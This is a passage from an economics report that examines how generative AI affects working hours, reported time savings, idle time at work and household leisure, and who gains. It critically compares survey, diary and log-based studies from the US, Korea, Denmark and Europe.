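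The estimate has also changed between versions. In February 2025 Jiang and colleagues reported 3.15 hours, and they later replaced their own reconstruction of the Eisfeldt score with the original. Emory Business' *artificial intelligence and the extended workday* (2025), an article from Jiang's university, gave 3.5 hours and described this as the effect of moving to a job with high exposure, but ATUS doesn't follow people between jobs. The differences between the three figures are well within the margin of error, so they are less worrying than the size of all three.

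Few people used these tools at work in 2023. If the share of workers using ChatGPT was 25 percentage points higher at the 75th percentile of exposure than at the 25th, each additional user would have had to work 15 hours a week longer to produce an average difference of 3.75 hours. Even in later surveys, according to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule* (2026), workers report saving only 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours with generative AI, which is 30 to 46 minutes of a 35-hour week. AI could lengthen the week without saving any time, for instance if people spend evenings learning to use it, but an effect five times the reported saving needs stronger evidence than one year of diaries.

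Another problem is that the patent score measures closeness to digital technology in general for most of the period. Its high-impact patents include Microsoft's auto-completion from 2002 and Apple's multi-touch gestures from 2013. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, compared several exposure scores with the share of workers in each of 141 occupations who said they used generative AI. A score for the machine learning that existed before chatbots had a correlation of −0.01 with use, while the increase in exposure since then had a correlation of 0.71. The long-run result of 2.25 hours may therefore be real but still be weak evidence about chatbots.

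### Remote work in the same occupations

Many of the occupations most exposed to AI are office jobs that people began doing from home in 2020. Pabilonia and Vernon (2025), in *How did the remote work revolution change our work and leisure time?*, compared employees' diaries from 2017–18 and 2023–24. Before the pandemic, fully remote employees did less paid work on an average day than people who went in to a workplace. By 2023–24 the difference had disappeared. If remote employees did some of this catching up between 2022 and 2023, it would appear as an effect of AI in the ChatGPT comparison, which adjusts for trends by state and industry but not for whether an occupation can be done remotely.

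Other evidence in the same diaries points against a longer working week. Men's time on work and work-related travel fell from 6.44 to 6.12 hours a day, and they slept about 19 minutes longer. Women slept about 21 minutes longer, with no significant change in work. Pabilonia and Vernon also cite a study by Christos Makridis, who found that work time fell and leisure rose between 2019 and 2023 in jobs that people could do entirely from home. This finding and the ChatGPT result could both be true if hours in those jobs fell until 2022 and then partly recovered. In that case, some of the apparent effect of AI would be recovery from a pandemic dip.

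Remote work and AI exposure are hard to separate even with better data. Dominski and colleagues found that the number of workers under 30 had fallen in exposed occupations. Adjusting for the change in remote work hardly affected that result, but also adjusting for the level of remote work cut the estimate by up to about half and made it less precise.

### Working hours up to mid-2026

The latest version of Dominski and colleagues' study, from November 2026, uses the Current Population Survey up to June 2026. The survey is much larger than ATUS, and by 2026 many more people were using AI at work. The researchers had language models from three companies rate 19,281 work tasks, split into smaller steps, at four stages of AI: machine learning before chatbots, chatbots, reasoning models and agents that can carry out long tasks by themselves. An occupation's exposure at each stage averages three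 ratings:

E = [A + B + (100 − C)] / 3

Exposure is calculated from the percentage of time AI could save, the percentage of the work it could complete alone, and the percentage in which people keep an advantage. An occupation with 40%, 30% and 50% on these measures would have an exposure of 40. Average exposure across occupations rose from 12 before chatbots to 45 with agents.

Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, weekly hours per worker rose by 12 minutes (0.20 hours) for each additional standard deviation of exposure, relative to other occupations with similar workers. The most and least exposed quarters of occupations are about 2.6 standard deviations apart, which implies a relative increase of roughly half an hour a week for the most exposed quarter. That is a seventh of the ChatGPT estimate from the diaries, even though this comparison uses more extreme groups and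 a longer period. The same method found no significant effect in the years before ChatGPT.

Even this half-hour increase comes mostly from a change in who holds the jobs. The share of part-time workers fell by 0.74 percentage points per standard deviation of AI exposure. If full-time workers average 42 hours and part-time workers 20, that shift alone raises the average by 0.16 hours. When Dominski and colleagues instead followed each occupation quarter by quarter, they found a rise of 0.01 hours, and their margin of error excludes a rise of more than about ten minutes. Hourly pay also rose in exposed occupations, but not among workers of the same type.

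The two American studies therefore agree, at most, that hours in exposed jobs have not fallen. They cover slightly different changes because the newer study starts in early 2023 and would miss a jump in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, though hardly anyone had built the tool into their work by then. Dominski and colleagues describe the evidence on part-time work as limited and mixed. The research they cite from other countries is mostly about employment. Finnish and Norwegian records show little effect on young workers, while a British study finds a decline in their employment.

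In the United States, the larger change is also in who gets hired. The number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation increase in exposure, mainly in office and customer service jobs. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had worked in those occupations, which suggests that employers hired fewer newcomers. Average hours per worker do not capture that loss, and neither does a diary study organised by occupation, because someone who has never had a job has no occupation to score.

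## Who keeps the working time that AI saves

Average hours in American jobs exposed to AI have barely changed, yet people who use AI at work report that it saves them an hour or more a week. An accountant whose monthly report now takes four hours instead of five can use the saved hour to prepare a report for another client, do a different part of her job, idle at her desk, or go home early. An extra report adds to GDP, but other tasks add to it only if they help produce something that customers pay for.

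### How much time people save

Economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey about 5,000 American adults online every quarter. They ask people who used generative AI for their job in the previous week how much longer the same work would have taken without it. The answers range from less than one hour to more than four, and non-users count as zero. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), a series in the St. Louis Fed's database, the time saved rose from 1.4% of all working hours in late 2024 to 2.2% in the spring of 2026. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that by then 39.2% of employed adults had used the tools for work in the previous week. If these users work average hours, they each save about 5.5% of their working time, or 2.2 hours of a 40-hour week.

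The saved time is unevenly spread even among people with the same job. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five detailed occupations, more than a fifth of workers use AI, but the share exceeds 70% in only one occupation in six.

Europeans report larger savings, with the median user saving three hours a week, or 7.7% of median working time, in a European Central Bank survey described in Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). In the same survey, 61% of highly educated workers used AI, compared with 37% of the less educated. But users in every group used it on about two and a half to three days a week, so who gets the saved time probably depends mostly on who uses AI at all.

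People are poor judges of how much time they save. Some doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, computer logs showed that clinicians saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, a little over an hour in a five-day week. Yet most clinicians in the pilot said they saved hours a week just on record-keeping outside clinic time. The gap is harder to explain because the logs covered only the heaviest users, who should have saved the most.

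Consultants' surveys produce much higher numbers. In BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), 52% of regular users claimed to save at least eight hours a week. The share was 60% among leaders and 42% among frontline office staff. These totals are hard to believe compared with the logs. The gap between leaders and frontline staff is more plausible, since leaders have more freedom to choose which tasks to hand over to AI.

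### Slack

Suh and Oh (2026) looked most directly for slack in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. The two Bank of Korea economists surveyed 5,512 Korean workers aged 15 to 64 online in May and June 2025. They asked for total weekly hours and, separately, for hours actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time. Respondents picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation and estimated how AI had changed the time each one took. They also rated their current output against a pre-AI level of 100. All the study's figures are therefore workers' own estimates.

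Working time fell by 3.8% among the 37.4% of workers who had used generative AI for work in the previous week, or by an average of 1.4% across all workers. About half of the users reported saving almost no time, a small group reported saving more than 20%, and some said their work now took longer. A single task accounted for around 70% of a typical user's saving. Newcomers saved more than veterans, by 1.9 percentage points for a 20-year difference in experience.

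People who saved more time did not report larger increases in output. The correlation between the two was 0.008, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Errors in people's estimates pull any correlation towards zero, but they would have to be extremely large to explain this result alone. If only a quarter of the variation in each answer reflected real differences between people, a true correlation of 0.5 would still show up as about 0.13.

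A correlation of zero doesn't mean that output stayed flat, though. Suppose one clerk writes the same number of letters in 20% less time, and a colleague writes 25% more letters in the same time. Both now write 25% more letters per hour, but a workforce made up of such people would show a negative correlation between time saved and extra output. The Korean result still undermines the common habit of converting hours saved directly into a forecast of GDP.

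The share of time at work that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or 31 minutes of a 40-hour week. Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the gain primarily in this form. But if people spend 90% of their time at work actually working, a 3.8% saving in working time frees 3.4% of the total, and the extra leisure accounts for less than two-fifths of that. The rest must have gone into other tasks or fewer hours at work.

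Users who saved more time were more satisfied with their work, even after adjusting for changes in output. On a scale from −5 to +5, each percentage point of time saved was associated with a 0.039-point rise in satisfaction, compared with 0.007 for each percentage point of extra output. The average time saving corresponds to a rise of only about 0.15 points. People who like AI may also overrate the time it saves and their satisfaction.

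Suh and Oh suggest that many employees have fixed amounts of work, so those who finish early gain nothing by producing more. This is an interpretation of the pattern, since they do not compare workers with and without quotas.

### Other tasks

In Denmark, few workers reported spending the time that AI saved them on breaks or leisure. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces, all in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, such as accountants, teachers and software developers. An earlier version of the paper (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reported an average time saving of 3%. Among chatbot users, 85% said they had moved saved time to other job tasks, about 30% had spent more time on the task that AI had shortened, and fewer than 10% had taken more breaks or leisure. Some gave more than one answer, so the shares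 add up to more than 100%.

Fortune (2025) reported that workers put more than 80% of their saved time into other tasks. But the underlying percentages are shares of workers, not of time, so a teacher who moved five minutes counts as much as a programmer who moved five hours. Humlum told the magazine that the important question was whether the task people move on to is productive.

Some of these other tasks exist only because of AI. About 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots in workplaces where the employer encouraged or invested in the tools, compared with 8% where the employer did nothing to promote them. Checking output or dealing with ethics and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related work, and fitting the tools into the workplace made up 26%. Time spent correcting a chatbot's draft should be subtracted from the time saved. Workday, a software company, surveyed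 3,200 business leaders and estimated that such rework takes up nearly 40% of the time saved, as reported in The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week*.

AI also takes time from people who don't use it. Among Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot at work, 10% reported extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it. The American series cannot measure such losses, because it sets every non-user's time saving to zero and gives users no way to report that they lost time to AI.

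Research inside one American technology company shows how other tasks can take up more than the time AI saves. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at Berkeley's business school, observed the 200-person firm for eight months and conducted more than 40 interviews for a study with Aruna Ranganathan. Ye told Laura Counts, who writes for the school, that people took on work that used to belong to colleagues, sent prompts over lunch and in the evening, and kept several AI jobs running during meetings. Managers often had not asked for this. As expectations adjusted, the extra work became normal.

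A study of one company without a comparison group cannot show how common this is, but it offers a mechanism for the longer weeks that Jiang and colleagues found in exposed occupations. Employees also found using AI exciting in the moment, but felt busier and more stretched when they looked back over their work as a whole. A measure that averages feelings through the day, as the U-index does, could therefore improve while strain grew.

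### More output, or a free evening

Software logs don't depend on workers' memory. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study an experiment in which 66 large firms randomly gave half of 7,137 office workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into email, documents and video meetings. Each firm kept to the random split for six months between September 2023 and October 2024. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the product, but the random assignment makes this the best evidence on how such a tool affects an ordinary office week.

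The workers had been spending 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours on average, and by an estimated 3.6 hours for people who used it in at least half of the weeks. They replied to as many email threads as before. Their time in meetings and in Word did not change significantly, nor did the number of documents they completed, so the logs contain little evidence that they produced more.

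For regular users, about 50 minutes of the saving came from email outside normal working hours. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that people kept some of the saved time for themselves, although we can't rule out from the logs that they did other work then. The rest of the saving fell within the working day. Regular users gained almost four hours a week of concentration time, which the researchers define as blocks of at least 30 minutes without email, but an analyst could spend those blocks building a budget or reading the football news.

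Doctors' output is easier to count. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, a 2026 study by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, compared 1,809 clinicians who received AI scribes with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic health systems. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, those with scribes spent 16 fewer minutes writing notes but only 13 fewer minutes in the records system overall. They saw about half a patient more per week, an increase of 1.7%.

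A clinician with 30 scheduled hours saves about 50 minutes a week in total. If a visit takes 25 minutes, the extra half visit takes about 12, so about a quarter of the saved time went into more output. The clinicians did not spend significantly less time on records outside working hours. Healthcare Dive reports that they may have used the time for other work, such as answering patients' messages or checking documentation.

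Women were an exception, doing about six fewer minutes of after-hours work for every eight patient hours. Most of the clinicians chose to use a scribe, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised one. Rotenstein and colleagues describe two randomised trials, each at one site. In one, a scribe cut documentation time by 9.5%, while a rival product made no significant difference. In the other, total time in the records system fell, but after-hours work did not fall once the researchers excluded outliers.

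### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ less on how much time AI saves than on where that time goes. The table converts each estimate to a 40-hour week, which for clinicians means 40 hours of scheduled patient time.

| Study | Workers | Period | How researchers measured time | Saving per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRED | US employed adults | Spring 2026 | Own estimate of extra hours needed without AI | 2.2 hours |
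| Cyprus Mail | European workers | 2026 | Own estimate | 3 hours (median) |
| Suh and Oh | Korean workers | Mid-2025 | Own estimate, task by task | 1.5 hours |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | 11 exposed Danish occupations | Late 2024 | Own estimate | 1.2 hours |
| Dillon and colleagues | Staff at 66 large firms | 2023–24 | Email logs | 1.3 hours with access, 3.6 with regular use |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | US clinicians | 2023–25 | Patient-record logs | 1.1 hours |

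The Korean and Danish findings on slack conflict. If only a tenth of Korean users had taken more idle time, each would have needed more than five extra idle hours a week to produce the average rise of 1.3 points. One likely reason for the conflict is the wording of the questions. Koreans reported their total hours and their actual working hours, and the difference was counted as idle time. Danes had to say that they used the time AI saved for breaks or leisure, in a survey that reached them through Statistics Denmark. People may be more willing to report two numbers than to admit to idling.

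Official records have the opposite weakness, because they miss free time within the recorded working day. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to government data on pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after November 2022. They found no effect on either pay or hours and could rule out changes of more than 2%. The data would have shown it if users had taken the whole 3% saving as shorter recorded hours. But an office worker who finishes at three and stays until five is still recorded as working a full day.

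In the Copilot experiment, the median worker had only one close colleague with the tool, so nobody could redesign meetings or shift work between people. The American time saving has since grown by half in a year and a half. Suh and Oh expect output to rise as workers gain experience, though they think this will also require new incentives and reorganised jobs. If they are right, the slack they found in 2025 may be temporary.

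How people are paid should also affect who keeps the time AI saves. Suppose AI raises a translator's output from 500 words an hour to 625. A freelancer who earns 6 cents a word now gives up $37.50 for every idle hour instead of $30, so she has more reason to keep translating. A salaried translator with a quota of 20,000 words a week finishes in 32 hours and can idle for the other eight without losing pay, unless her boss notices. A translator with the same quota who earns $30 an hour loses $240 if she goes home after 32 hours, so she has a reason to make the work last.

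There is little direct evidence on pay schemes. Bick, Blandin and Deming's team found that occupations where people use AI more than exposure scores predict tend to give workers a lot of autonomy. The researchers suggest that autonomy gives people a stronger incentive to produce more. Korean employees with fixed quotas have less incentive to do so, which may be why more of their saved time turned into slack.

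### What slack is worth, and who can take it back

The Danish records show no gain in pay either. Chatbot users earned 4% to 9% more than similar non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT existed. Even people who said they saved more than an hour a day had no measurable rise in pay. A 1.5% pay rise, worth half of the average time saved, would fall within the margin of error, but 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

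One explanation Humlum and Vestergaard consider is that workers value the tool as a perk and accept the same wage for easier or more engaging work. Workers would then have gained something that pay data don't capture. Another is that users overestimate the benefit. The scribe logs support that view, though the Copilot logs show that some of the time saved is real.

In the first section's example, ten workers finish their 400 hours of weekly work in 320 and spend the other 80 idle at their desks. If each would pay $10 to turn an hour of work into an idle hour at the office, the idle time is worth $800 a week to them. Neither GDP nor the hours statistics would record that value. In Korea, the extra idle time averages 12 minutes a week across all workers, including those who don't use AI.

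The employer can take this gain away without changing anyone's contract. Suppose the employer notices the idle time and raises the weekly quota from 1,000 units to 1,250 at the same wage. Real output rises by 25%, and official productivity rises with it, although the AI hasn't changed. The workers lose $800 worth of ease, but that loss isn't subtracted in any statistic. The official figures therefore understate the gain while workers have the slack, and overstate the new gain when the employer removes it.

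An owner who wants to find the slack can do so. The European Commission (2025) surveyed more than 70,000 workers across the EU, and 37% said their employers use AI and other tools to monitor working hours. Even without monitoring, a manager can learn how long a task now takes by trying the tool, and has a reason to act if a competitor charges less. In the company that Ye studied, employees raised the standard themselves.

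An idle hour at the office is worth less than one at home, so a statistic for the share of saved time that workers keep would have to list idle time at work separately from time off and higher pay. In the Danish data, the workers whose pay rose were chatbot users who changed occupation. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people, but job changers often get a raise anyway, so AI may not be the cause.

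Any slack probably goes mostly to graduates, because they use AI more. In Korea, people with a four-year degree were 13 percentage points more likely to use AI for work than otherwise similar people who had only finished high school, though users in both groups saved about the same share of their time. Slack could therefore be narrowing the leisure gap between graduates and other Americans without changing the gap that time diaries record.

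## AI and time at home

At home, no employer can take back the time that AI saves. A parent who finishes a school application in ten minutes instead of an hour keeps the other fifty minutes. Gains at home could therefore turn into free time more directly than gains at work, but far fewer researchers have looked for them. The main study of what households do after they start using a chatbot found a large rise in leisure on home computers. Some rise is plausible, but not one that large.

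### Browsing before and after ChatGPT

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing records from Comscore, which offers households free software and other rewards for letting it track their browsing. The records cover more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. The main estimates compare 2022 with 2024 for 42,886 of these households.

A language model sorted 160,000 websites by purpose. It labelled Google, Amazon and school platforms productive, and Facebook, Instagram and ESPN leisure. YouTube and the portal MSN counted as mixed. In 2021 productive sites took up about 55% of browsing time and mixed sites about 27%.

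Comparing households that tried ChatGPT with those that didn't would be misleading. Someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, without the first causing the second. So the researchers predicted adoption from households' browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They measured each household's exposure as the share of its browsing time spent on sites, such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet, where ChatGPT could do at least four of the five main activities. After adjusting for income, age, city and the broad topics a household read about, they assumed that this share affected later changes in browsing only by making ChatGPT more useful.

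A household one standard deviation higher in exposure was 2.5 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT by the end of 2024. Its leisure browsing also grew by about 3.8% more. If ChatGPT explains all of that extra growth, the 2.5 additional adopters in every hundred households must have produced it:

0.038 / 0.025 ≈ 1.5

The result is in logarithms. A rise of 1.5 (150 log points) means adopters spent about 4.5 times as long on leisure sites as they otherwise would have. The table gives the estimates as multiples, with margins of error calculated from the published test statistics.

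| Browsing time | Estimated effect of adopting ChatGPT | Margin of error | Simple comparison of adopters with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | × 3.5 | 1.3 to 9.5 | × 1.7 |
| Leisure sites | × 4.5 | 1.1 to 18.5 | × 1.5 |
| Productive sites | × 1.0 | 0.4 to 2.8 | × 1.7 |
| Mixed sites | × 0.75 | 0.2 to 2.6 | × 1.5 |

The claim that productive browsing stayed the same is weakly supported, because the estimate is compatible with a fall of more than half or with more than a doubling. In the simple comparison, adopters' productive browsing grew more than their leisure browsing.

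Some evidence supports the direction of the result. More and less exposed households did not diverge in the year before ChatGPT came out, and leisure browsing rose mainly in 2024, when use was growing fastest. Search engines' share of adopters' browsing fell by about 18 percentage points, while gaming's share rose by 10 points. In the half-hours when people used ChatGPT, productive sites took up 80% of their browsing time, 25 points more than among similar households that never used it.

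*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) followed 1,008 households from the week they began using ChatGPT regularly. Their conventional searches rose briefly and then declined. The decline fits the idea that chatbots replace searching, but the initial rise suggests that people take up ChatGPT when they have a new project or need to find a job, which is the problem Blank and colleagues were trying to avoid.

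### Where the extra leisure came from

Suppose a household spends ten hours a week on its home computer, of which 5.5 are productive and 1.5 are leisure, roughly the average mix in 2021. If leisure browsing grows to 4.5 times that, it takes up about five more hours a week. Productive browsing doesn't fall, so most of those hours must have come from something Comscore could not record, such as television, sleep, time with other people or scrolling on a phone. If adopters merely moved some scrolling from the phone to the computer, it would appear in the study as extra leisure.

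The study therefore shows that people spent more time on their computers, but not that they had more free time. Blank and colleagues conclude that households were better off, which follows if people gave up something they valued less, but nobody can check that without knowing what they gave up. UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business* reports that the researchers discourage drawing conclusions about people's unpaid hours as a whole.

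The size of the effect is also hard to believe, because it implies that about 15 minutes a week with ChatGPT led to five more hours of leisure browsing. ChatGPT took up 0.40% of all browsing time in late 2024, and 16.3% of households had ever used it. That works out to about 2.5% of adopters' browsing time, or 15 minutes in a ten-hour week.

Splitting the sample by income makes the problem more obvious. Among low-income households the estimated rise in leisure browsing is 4.53 in logarithms, or about 93-fold, which would turn an hour and a half a week into almost 140 hours. For middle- and high-income households the estimates are much smaller and could be due to chance. Logarithms give heavy weight to households that go from a few minutes to a few hours, which may explain part of this.

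Two other features of the method could inflate the result. First, it estimates the effect only for households that adopted ChatGPT because of the sites they visited, not for people who adopted it because a colleague showed it to them. Second, many of the most exposed sites are for schoolwork. If a teenager did coursework on the family computer in 2021 and had left school by 2024, the household's browsing might have shifted towards games even without ChatGPT. The adjustments for age and reading topics remove some of this effect, but probably not all.

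### From browsing time to efficiency

Blank and colleagues also estimate how much faster ChatGPT makes productive tasks online. Their method is a version of the one that Aguiar and colleagues used to measure improvements in video games. They first looked at what people do when rain keeps them indoors. When total browsing rose by 1%, leisure browsing rose by 1.37% and productive browsing by 0.93%. If adopters' leisure browsing rose by 1.512 in logarithms, their productive browsing should therefore have risen by

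(0.931 / 1.374) × 1.512 = 1.02

It rose by only 0.01. The researchers attribute the gap of 1.01 to efficiency, on the reasoning that people needed no extra time because they were getting more done in the time they already spent. The model links the gap to the gain in efficiency, δ, by

(1 − η) × ln(1 + δ) = 1.01

Here η describes how people respond when a task gets faster. If η is zero, they do the same tasks as before and spend less time on them. If η is one, they do enough more that their total time stays the same.

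The published efficiency gain of 76% to 176% is not δ. The upper figure comes from treating the whole left-hand side as if it were the logarithm of the gain, since e^1.01 is about 2.76. The paper's table labels these figures "scaled", but the discussion compares them directly with gains of 25% to 56% in workplace experiments. The researchers' preferred settings put η at about 0.84, so the unscaled gain is much larger:

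ln(1 + δ) = 1.01 / 0.16 ≈ 6.3

That would make productive tasks about 500 times as fast. The lower figure of 76% assumes that ChatGPT also speeds up leisure, by half as much as it speeds up productive tasks, and would make productive tasks about 32 times as fast. An hour of productive browsing would then take between seven seconds and two minutes. A chatbot may save that much time on a question about a leaking tap, but not on the average hour of shopping, coursework and online banking. With other settings the scaled gain ranges from 1% to 176%, so the calculation is little help in estimating how much time AI saves at home.

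### Who uses AI at home

People who don't use AI don't benefit from it directly, however large the gain per household. Blank and colleagues describe a widening divide, and the table shows the share of households that had ever used ChatGPT on a home computer.

| Group | Late 2023 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| Older head of household | 6.3% | 10.6% |
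| Younger head of household | 14.1% | 24.1% |

The gap by income in the share of households that had used ChatGPT grew from 4.9 percentage points to 7.0, but the ratio between high-income and poorer households fell from 1.7 to 1.5. The gap in points matters more for counting who gains time, and the ratio matters more for judging whether poorer households are catching up. The gap by age grew from 7.8 points to 13.5, while the ratio stayed at a little over two.

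More recent surveys show much wider use but similar gaps between groups. In June 2025, 40.2% of households with incomes under $25,000 used AI, compared with 76.7% of those with $150,000 or more, according to Census Bureau data in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). The Phoenix Center, analysing the same survey, found that use rises strongly with education and income and falls strongly with age. In February 2026, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 or over, according to Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans 50 and older don’t use chatbots* (2026).

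The evidence against a lasting divide comes from the research organisation NORC, which found that adoption was growing fastest among lower-income Americans and that people with less education had made the largest gains. But fast growth from a low base can still leave a wide gap. Parents may also pass the difference on to their children. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) found that better-off parents also give their teenagers more encouragement to use AI.

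Trying a chatbot once saves little time, so frequent use is a better guide to who benefits. The share of American adults who used AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. Park (2026) reports in *The Gender Gap in AI* that similar shares of men and women now use chatbots, but men use them more often.

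High earners in full-time jobs start with less leisure, so if AI saves richer households more time at home, leisure could become more equal while living standards become less equal. A researcher who tracked only the leisure gap would mistake this for progress towards equality.

### What people ask chatbots about

Usage logs show which household tasks people use AI for. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, analysed 14.65 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April 2026. Software removed personal details, summarised the conversations and grouped similar ones, and Google's Gemini model matched the groups to ATUS activity codes. About 10 million of the interactions came from the Gemini app and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, and 86.5% of these were unrelated to paid work. This figure excludes AI in Google's office software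 and most corporate use, so it overstates the share of all AI use that is unrelated to paid work.

Leisure accounted for 26.4% of these conversations worldwide, education for 20.7% and household activities for 11%. Iscenko and colleagues compared each activity's share of non-work conversations in the United States with its share of the time Americans spend awake and not working. The share of conversations was 5.8 times the share of time for education, and almost 20 times for government services and civic duties. For eating and drinking, the share of time was about 18 times the share of conversations.

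These ratios don't measure time savings. Suppose government services take up 0.1% of the 84 hours a week that someone is awake and not working, or about five minutes. If their share of conversations were 20 times as large, it would be 2%, but AI could still save at most those five minutes. Conversations also differ in how much time they save. A student who saves a minute on each of forty homework questions gains 40 minutes, while two conversations about a tax return might save four hours. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether anyone saved time or got what they wanted.

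Nobody has measured how much household time AI saves overall, so the researchers illustrate its possible value with assumed savings. Americans spend 17.8 hours a week on cooking, shopping, cleaning, child care and similar work. At $12.02 an hour, saving 0.5% of that time would be worth $14.9 billion a year, and saving 5% would be worth $149 billion. These percentages are far below the two household estimates the researchers cite, which they thought might not be representative of everything people use AI for at home. They read Blank and colleagues' results as a time saving of 43% to 64% on some online tasks. A 2023 forecast by Hertog and colleagues, which includes robots, put the possible saving on unpaid domestic work at 50% to 60%. The researchers' summary also values a saving of 30 minutes a week at about $100 billion, though the same wage and population give about $84 billion.

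Whether AI saves more time at home for women or men depends on which chores it can shorten. Men spend up to 30% less time than women on household work, so an equal percentage saving would free more of women's time. But people use Gemini mostly to research purchases and manage the household, and much less for cooking and cleaning, which take far more hours. Iscenko and colleagues note that men's heavier use of AI could also reverse women's advantage.

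### Ranking household tasks by value

*LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models handle personal tasks such as moving flat or finding child care. OpenAI took its list of household tasks from time-use surveys but chose not to rank them by time. It judged time spent to be "often a poor proxy for value", because choosing health insurance takes little time but matters a great deal, and a chatbot can't take over sleeping or eating, which fill much of the day.

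Researchers asked 3,837 Americans how much they would have paid in 2025 for a perfect digital assistant's help with each activity, and kept the answers of the 1,826 who passed all the comprehension and attention checks. Across 148 activities, the answers add up to more than $1.7 trillion a year. Household activities and services came first at $505 billion, followed by caring for others at $329 billion. Leisure, the largest category of conversations with Google's AI, came to $77 billion, or about 4% of the total.

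The total is probably far too high. It implies about $6,360 a year for each adult, but each person priced at most 30 activities and never saw the combined price. Someone who would pay $100 for help with each of twenty chores might not pay $2,000 for all of them. Willingness to pay also rises with income, so the ranking gives extra weight to what richer people want done.

The test does show that AI can already do some of this work. Yang and colleagues built 169 tasks from real people's circumstances and ran OpenAI's models on them. Newer models scored higher, but the most persistent failure was incorrect information or advice, which takes the user time to find and correct.

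### Work that moves between the market and the home

AI can also move work from paid professionals to households. Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026), in *AI, household time, and productivity*, point out that official productivity may fall when this happens, because the statistics cover only paid work. Suppose 1,000 hours of paid work include ten by tax advisers who bill $200 an hour, and the other 990 each produce $60. Average output is $61.40 an hour. If the advisers' clients start doing their own returns with AI and the advisers stop working, the average drops to $60, though everyone else works as before. If the ten hours had been proofreading at $25 an hour, the average would have risen slightly.

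The client's time diary can be just as misleading. It records the leisure given up to do the tax return but not the fee saved, so a client who is better off can appear worse off.

So far, the shift from hiring people to using AI looks small. USAFacts reports that 4.5% of adults, or about 12 million people, said they had used AI instead of hiring a person. There is room for more. Coyle and colleagues calculate that services households could often provide for themselves, such as child care, home health care and food service, grew from about 11% of American non-farm employment in 1990 to 15.7% in 2025. A chatbot can't do much of a nursery worker's job, however, so households are more likely to start with paperwork, advice and planning.

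Some households will use AI for things that nobody did for them before. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that paperwork stops eligible people from claiming benefits. With a chatbot's help, a family that could never have paid an adviser may spend two more hours on forms but receive hundreds of dollars a month.

### Time spent with AI itself

AI can also take up free time. People may talk to a chatbot for fun, or keep refining a holiday plan they would once have settled in an hour. More than a quarter of conversations in Google's data concern leisure, but that category includes asking which film to watch as well as chatting for its own sake, and the researchers didn't report how long people spent.

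The browsing records measure time, but they end in 2024 and leave out phones. ChatGPT's share of home browsing rose from 0.14% to 0.40% in a year, but use has spread so much since then that these figures are a poor guide to 2026. If the 19% of adults who use AI almost every day each spent 15 minutes of their free time on it, the average across all adults would be about three minutes a day. That would be hard to detect in ATUS diaries even if people remembered to report it. A person who replaced 15 minutes of television with 15 minutes of chatbot use would also have as much leisure as before.

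## Indicators for tracking who gains from advanced AI

Interviewers for the American Time Use Survey (ATUS) don't yet ask about AI, so researchers can't link a person's leisure to their AI use. In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) asked for comments on a plan to add AI questions. With these questions, ATUS would be the first federal survey to connect AI use with a record of a person's whole day. But a diary can't show who owns the AI companies or whether a person chose their free time, so tracking the gains will take several indicators, some of which are not yet published.

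### The AI questions planned for 2027

The bureau wants to ask the questions for two years from January 2027. It hopes to learn whether people have used AI tools and for which tasks, how use differs between occupations and demographic groups, and how it relates to time spent on work, education, household work and leisure. The District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026) quotes these aims from the notice. Anyone who wanted to see the draft questions had to ask the bureau for a copy.

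If interviewers ask only whether someone has used AI, researchers can sort diaries into users and non-users. If they ask about each activity, researchers could see whether an hour spent on the family accounts involved a chatbot, but the interview would take longer. The Department of Labor expected an earlier set of extra questions, about leave and flexible jobs, to take five minutes per person, which is too little time to go through the 19 activities in an average diary.

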